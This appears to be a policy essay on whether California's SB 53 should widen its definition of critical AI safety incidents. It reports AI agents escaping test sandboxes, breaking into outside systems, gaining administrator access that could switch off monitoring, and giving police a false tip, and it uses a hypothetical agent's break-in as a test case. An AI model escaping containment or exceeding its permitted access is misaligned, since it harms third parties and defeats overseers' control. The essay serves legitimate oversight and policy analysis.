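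Others have changed sides, but Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who urged Newsom to stop the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna said that regulation should come from the federal government. His argument has some force because the attack crossed state lines as soon as it reached the internet, but the country had no comprehensive federal AI law at the time.

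### Other containment failures in 2026

Other AI models have also escaped containment. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system and messaged a researcher who had challenged it to do so, KQED reported. It then went beyond the challenge by devising a way to reach the wider internet. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model.

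More cases emerged over the following months. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to the working systems of outside organizations, according to Mission Local. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several others and cites the news reports behind them. Four nonprofit groups filed the complaint against five AI companies in November.

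| Event | Developer | Main obstacle to a report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model broke out of an isolated system at a researcher's request, then reached the wider internet | Anthropic | No reported injury, and the researcher had asked for the escape |
| Agents hijacked a German website in May | OpenAI | No reported injury |
| An unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub | OpenAI | No reported injury, and no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI |
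| An agent gained access to an Australian government health database | OpenAI | No reported injury, since exposed records are not bodily harm |
| A model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Anthropic | It misled the police and not its developer |
| Agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems | OpenAI | Whether they used deception, and whether it demonstrated greater catastrophic risk |

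The Philadelphia case perhaps came closest to causing bodily injury. If officers had acted on the tip and hurt somebody during an arrest, Anthropic might have had a reportable loss of control. The police evidently recognized the tip as false, so there was nothing to report under that part of the definition. Whether a model's mistake counts as a critical safety incident can therefore depend on how the recipient of its message responds.

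The attack on OpenAI's own systems may be the second-best candidate for the deception limb, after the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised the company's internal infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access. An administrator can often change permissions and switch off monitoring, so agents with that access might be able to subvert almost any control. But the complaint's introduction does not describe how they got it. They probably deceived someone if they impersonated an employee, but may not have if they used a software flaw.

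Nobody outside the companies knows how many such events there have been. Citing press reports, the four nonprofits allege that companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. These figures presumably include both serious attacks and minor trespasses, and the companies that look hardest will find the most. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not prove they had none, a point supported by Meta's later disclosure.

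### What Cal OES has received

The public cannot tell how many critical safety incident reports, if any, developers have filed since the Act took effect in January 2026. The reports are confidential, and the agency's annual summaries do not begin until 2027.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. Because the definition leaves out so much, an absence of reports would not show whether companies were fully complying with the law or ignoring it.

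It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent Cal OES a report on the Hugging Face breach anyway. Snow's statement covers only what his agency thought the law required. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, but those authorities could be federal.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

The state got more information by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the breach in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. On the public evidence, few if any of those events would have been critical safety incidents, because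 the third limb of the definition covers a loss of control only if it causes injury.

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His office's summary of the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

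The suit rests on two older bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI broke it by running dangerous tests and giving the public false assurances about them. He also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, the surrender of money OpenAI gained and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

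These theories do not require bodily injury or a billion dollars of damage. The claim about false assurances depends on the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did. The complaint alleges that the company failed to put in place the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the dangers of advanced models. The nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, including people the agents never reached.

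The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The accounts of the suit by Headwaters Wire and by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describe no claim that OpenAI failed to file an incident report. The complaint could still allege a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows plaintiffs to sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

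Bonta had an obvious reason to avoid the reporting rule, since Cal OES had told the Assembly that no report was required and OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted Snow in their reply. SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its own published framework looks more promising. But OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53, so a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework may not violate the Act.

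The size of the penalty also depends on which law applies. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person the company had misled. An injunction restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either amount.

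Bonta also alleges OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the Attorney General had to go to court for the kind of information an incident-reporting law might be expected to provide.

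OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give some support to the claim that the problem is widespread. They are less useful for judging whether OpenAI kept its own promises about monitoring, which a court has yet to decide.

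## Proposals to widen the definition

Only the Legislature can change which events count as critical safety incidents. The Department of Technology's annual review does not cover that definition, and Cal OES can only designate equivalent federal reporting standards. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but not the definition of an incident. The California Assembly (2025) listed the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

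If the legislature passes a bill to amend the statute by a simple majority in 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

Since July 2026, OpenAI, several research groups and the state have proposed wider reporting. To compare their proposals, suppose that an AI agent taking a programming test finds an open connection out of its test environment. It guesses a password, gets into a parcel company's network and reads customers' delivery records, looking for data that would help it finish the test. The company shuts it out an hour later. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $40,000.

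Under the enacted definition, the three limbs that require harm do not apply. The deception limb applies only if the agent also misled its own developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the developer probably has nothing to report. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) looked at the real escapes at the end of November and concluded that none had clearly met the law's threshold.

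### OpenAI's request

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in a LinkedIn post by its global affairs team on 21 August, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, no other major AI laboratory had yet called for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's "confidential information".

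The break-in at the parcel company fits this description, since the agent got past a password and read private records. The word "could" suggests that a failed attempt might count too. But the conduct has to meet both conditions, and an agent that hijacks a public website, as OpenAI's agents did in Germany in May, defeats the site's security without necessarily exposing anything confidential. An attack on the developer's own systems is also outside the description because it involves no third party. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal controls, but a security requirement does not by itself require anyone to report a failure.

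SB 53 already covers models that a developer is still training, so that part of OpenAI's request would change less than it seems to. The request would also add an event that requires no injury, and a duty to monitor for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. A duty to monitor matters because the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, and a company that monitors its agents poorly may never discover an incident. OpenAI does not seem to have proposed a new deadline, so the 15 days would presumably apply if the Legislature added this event to the definition.

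Nathan Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's remark about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", since the company had not backed the bill until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI made its request days before the legislative session ended, and the Legislature did not change the definition.

### Researchers' proposals

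In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of 18 September, Zaheed Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. There is no agreed definition of a near miss in AI, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a working one: an event that "could have but did not ultimately result in harm".

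The break-in in the parcel case would count under this approach, as a harmful incident if exposing delivery records is a harm, or as a near miss if only physical injury matters. This is an advantage over the enacted law, because the developer would not have to find out what happened to people outside the company before deciding whether to report.

The difficulty is that "could have" has no obvious limit. An agent that deletes the wrong file on an engineer's laptop could have deleted a hospital's records if somebody had installed it there. Kara's examples are more serious, and include agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which other people might then have used in their own software. A statute would need some way to separate cases like these from the deleted file on the laptop.

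Two of Kara's other recommendations would help a wider definition work in practice. Kara calls for more reliable attribution of agents, so that a victim or investigator can trace an attack to the company whose model carried it out, and for a rule on what data developers must preserve. In the parcel case, the developer may not know its agent got out until the parcel company traces the intruder. If the developer has deleted the test logs by then, nobody may be able to explain how it happened. Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

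Arnold and Llerena had argued in July for a different trigger. They think developers should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are events that were unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in a high-risk field such as biology or hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. They would require a report of model theft or loss of control even if nobody is harmed, but they would not make reporting depend on concepts that are hard to prove, such as loss of control or deception.

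The parcel break-in would qualify on two grounds, even though guessing a password is not advanced hacking. The developer presumably did not expect the agent to leave the test, and the test environment plainly failed. The incident would qualify even if the developer never settled whether it had "lost control" of the agent, the kind of argument Arnold and Llerena want to avoid. They point out that the deception provision in the enacted law often requires a developer to know things that only an investigation could reveal, although a report is meant to start finding them out.

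Their test closely follows the purpose of incident reporting, but it would be hard to enforce as it stands. Whether an event is unexpected depends on what the developer expected, so a company that had grown used to escapes could stop reporting them. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency a narrow power to refine the list by regulation, so that it could set firmer rules and drop some kinds of event once people understood them well. This seems the right way to handle a list that will go out of date, but SB 53 has no similar provision.

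The Carnegie report of 10 November is less specific. Ziosi and colleagues conclude in its summary that California will need to ensure that developers report "sufficient information on serious incidents", but the summary does not define "serious" or propose a deadline. They cite models that gained unauthorized access to outside databases as an example of a danger that is no longer hypothetical, so they would probably want the parcel company case reported. The report may still influence how Cal OES handles the question, because Michael Chen, who helped write it, now works there. Two other contributors have moved to companies that the reporting rule covers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

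### The state's proposals

Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on the same day as Kara's brief. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to consult Cal OES and national experts and advise him on possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The agency was to consider, among other amendments, updating the definition of critical safety incidents to "include a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

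This wording identifies the new incidents by example. The parcel case closely resembles the examples, so an amendment that did what Newsom described would almost certainly cover it. Few if any of the reported escapes are known to have injured anyone, so the amendment would have to drop the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category or add a new category. The phrase "a range" leaves room to exclude minor cases. Newsom asked only about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of the change, so he had not yet committed to it. Even so, this was a considerable shift, because his administration had helped negotiate the narrower text a year before.

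Simply deleting "causing death or bodily injury" would be a mistake. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and the injury requirement makes that omission less important. Without the requirement, a developer that read "loss of control" broadly would have to report every agent that ignored an instruction, while one that read it narrowly might report only an agent that it could not switch off. The parcel company's intruder would be reportable under the first reading but not the second. Any amendment that keeps "loss of control" therefore needs to define it.

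The agency published its advice on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's summary gives the relevant recommendation as "expand safety incident reporting", and includes no new definition or deadline. The summary cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so the agency very probably had cases like the parcel company's in mind. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised the agency as outside experts.

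The agency also recommended letting the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. A report that arrived before anyone was hurt might then prevent injuries, and a two-week delay would be much harder to defend. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

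Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, introduced AB 1 on 7 December. Her *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) describes the bill as expanding incident reporting to include "recent loss-of-control incidents from this past summer". Two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also sponsor AB 1. Bauer-Kahan says she introduced the bill because it is unclear whether any incident over the past year met SB 53's threshold, and because most of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies' voluntary reports.

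AB 1 would cut the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 24 hours and the emergency deadline from 24 hours to one hour. A developer that discovered the parcel break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday would presumably have to report it by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. One hour is very short, but that deadline would apply only if lives were at imminent risk, and a company should be calling the police in that situation anyway.

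The wider definition would also fix part of the emergency rule. If loss of control counted without an injury, the duty to alert the authorities could apply before anyone was hurt. But Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention stolen weights. Unless the bill also amends the part of the definition that covers them, a developer whose model has been copied would still have nothing to report under that part until somebody was injured. The executive order does not mention stolen weights either. Of the proposals since July, only Arnold and Llerena's names model theft, perhaps because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights, while escapes were in the news all summer.

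Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would also cover more companies. It would treat a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 sets the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue. If the penalty clause still applied only to large developers, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would for the first time face a fine for failing to report.

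The table compares the parcel break-in with a near miss in which the same agent leaves its test environment but the parcel company's firewall stops it.

| Text or proposal | Deadline | Break-in succeeds | Firewall stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, enacted | 15 days | No, unless the deception limb applies | No, unless the deception limb applies |
| OpenAI's request | No new deadline reported | Yes | Arguably, because the conduct "could" have succeeded |
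| GovAI | None among its seven recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| Arnold and Llerena | Varies with severity | Yes | Yes, because the test environment failed |
| Ziosi | None in the summary | Probably | Unclear |
| Executive order | None | Almost certainly | Depends on the "range" |
| Agency's November report | None in the Governor's summary | Very probably | Unclear |
| AB 1 | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk | Almost certainly | Depends on how the bill defines loss of control |

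### The case for a narrow definition

A major advantage of the enacted definition is that it produces few reports. OpenAI alone has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. If developers had to report every such event within 24 hours, Cal OES could miss an important report among hundreds of unimportant ones. The developer's security staff would also have to write reports at a time when they should be stopping the agent.

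It is hard to know whether some unusual events are worth reporting to a state government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised.

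OpenAI's wording would probably exclude this episode, because submitting a public form does not bypass any security. The episode would probably fall under Arnold and Llerena's wording, because nobody expected the model to leave the practice site. Under a near-miss rule, whether it counted would depend on what harm the applications could have done. An official might reasonably want to know that a model had mistaken a live government website for an exercise, but would not need to know by the next day.

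Arnold and Llerena accept much of the objection about volume. They argue that only a small group of severe incidents needs a rapid response, and that many others, including the Hugging Face breach, may allow a slower one. If quick reporting would interfere with stopping the harm, the law could require a simple notice first and a full account after the developer has resolved the incident. They also suggest periodic reporting on models that the public cannot use, which could handle incidents like the visa applications better. These options are more sensible than applying AB 1's single 24-hour deadline to every incident, unless the first report can be very short.

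Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made a similar argument in a 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura acknowledged that the protections may be necessary. His objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI says takes a lot of engineering and computing power, than against reporting, since writing a few sentences about an incident costs little compared with training a frontier model.

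A vague definition would be a bigger problem than one that is expensive to comply with. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to report, so it should be able to tell in advance what it has to report. Death and bodily injury can usually be verified, but deciding whether an event "could have caused harm" requires guessing about something that didn't happen. Cautious legal departments will decide that nearly everything qualifies and less cautious ones that almost nothing does, so what the state receives will depend more on the developers' lawyers than on their AI.

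But a wide definition can also be clear. "A model gained access to a computer system that neither its developer nor its user had permission to access" would cover the parcel break-in without mentioning control, deception or catastrophe. The developer could usually tell from its own logs or the victim's whether this had happened. The enacted definition is quite vague even though it is narrow, because nobody can say with confidence when a catastrophic risk "materializes". The risk of vagueness is therefore only a weak reason to keep the existing triggers, though it is a reason to draft any new one carefully.

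Reporting near misses raises a more serious security concern than reporting disasters, because a near-miss report may describe a weakness that is still open, while the weakness behind a successful attack has often been fixed. A 24-hour deadline might force a developer to tell the state about a flaw in another company's software before that company had a fix. Over time, Cal OES would accumulate such reports, which would be useful to any hacker who gained access to them.

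The existing confidentiality rules deal with part of this. CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. SB 53 does not require a developer to include working attack code or the precise location of a flaw, and a "short and plain statement" can be useful without either. AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders to disclose information about an incident. If the Legislature adopts that power, it should also require the agency to protect details of a flaw until it is fixed, except where people need them to defend themselves.

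### Were the test environments to blame?

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments. He disputes that the models outsmarted their developers, a premise behind much of the alarm, and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. On this view, it matters little for safety whether the newest models are as formidable as their developers claim.

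If Thallam is right, a wider definition of an AI incident could be the wrong remedy. The lesson of most escapes would be that companies should isolate the test environment properly and check that it stays isolated. A rule requiring this would do more good than reports from companies that had failed to do it. Calling every such failure a "loss of control" could also mislead officials into treating ordinary carelessness as evidence that nobody can contain advanced AI.

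The argument fits the imaginary parcel case well, because the agent left through a connection that should not have been open. It also fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, since a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the company later backed away from treating that as the best explanation. It is less convincing for Hugging Face. OpenAI's sandbox had a connection that proved unsafe, but the agents got through it by finding a previously unknown flaw, and hundreds of them then joined an attack that nobody had ordered. Better isolation might have contained them, but their behavior would still have been worth knowing about.

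A faulty test environment can also be a good reason for a report. Officials cannot easily set a standard for weaknesses they have never heard of, and several reports of the same careless mistake would be strong evidence that the state needed a standard. Thallam's argument is a reason to prefer a trigger based on failures of containment, similar to SB 1047's clause on technical controls, over one based on what the model was trying to do. Thallam himself sees a case for incident reporting, though he would have Congress set it up.

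### Early reports and safe harbors

A wider definition could discourage developers from looking for incidents, since the companies that search hardest may seem the most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure already has this problem, because companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Compulsory reporting helps only if the law also sets a minimum standard for monitoring or risk assessment. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would be useful for this, whatever the company's motives.

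Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents voluntarily. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

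Kara proposes that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. A safe harbor protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions. For example, California might waive a penalty under SB 53 if a developer reported an escape within a day, preserved its logs and cooperated with an investigator. In the parcel case, an engineer who found the open connection would have less reason to fear that reporting it to the state would get the company fined.

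The protection should not extend to everything that led to the incident. If an incident report gave a developer immunity from claims like those in Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI, the developer could ignore its promises and avoid state action by filing a report. A narrower safe harbor could protect developers from penalties for minor breaches or limit how the state uses the report itself, while leaving the state free to prove serious misconduct from other evidence. Since nobody knows how much more candid this would make developers, a pilot is a sensible way to start.

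Informal contact is another option. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might brief a government agency on a new capability or early findings from its own tests. The developer and the agency agree on what is useful to share. Developers might speak more frankly this way than on a legal form, and the approach suits warnings that do not fit any definition. But it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because a developer can choose to withhold information.

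### Federal plans that could replace the state's rule

In October, a White House task force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to work out how they should do so. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

California's reporting duty still applies unless Cal OES designates a federal standard as equivalent and a developer chooses to follow it. Voluntary guidance might qualify if its standards were strict enough, and it would then bind any developer that chose it. But that developer might send its reports only to the federal government.

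A wider state definition would make this kind of replacement harder. If AB 1 became law, Cal OES could hardly treat a federal rule as equivalent if it covered only injuries or gave developers two weeks to report the parcel break-in. Congress could still override the state by passing a law. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America. If Congress set a ceiling instead, California could lose its power to require the wider reports.
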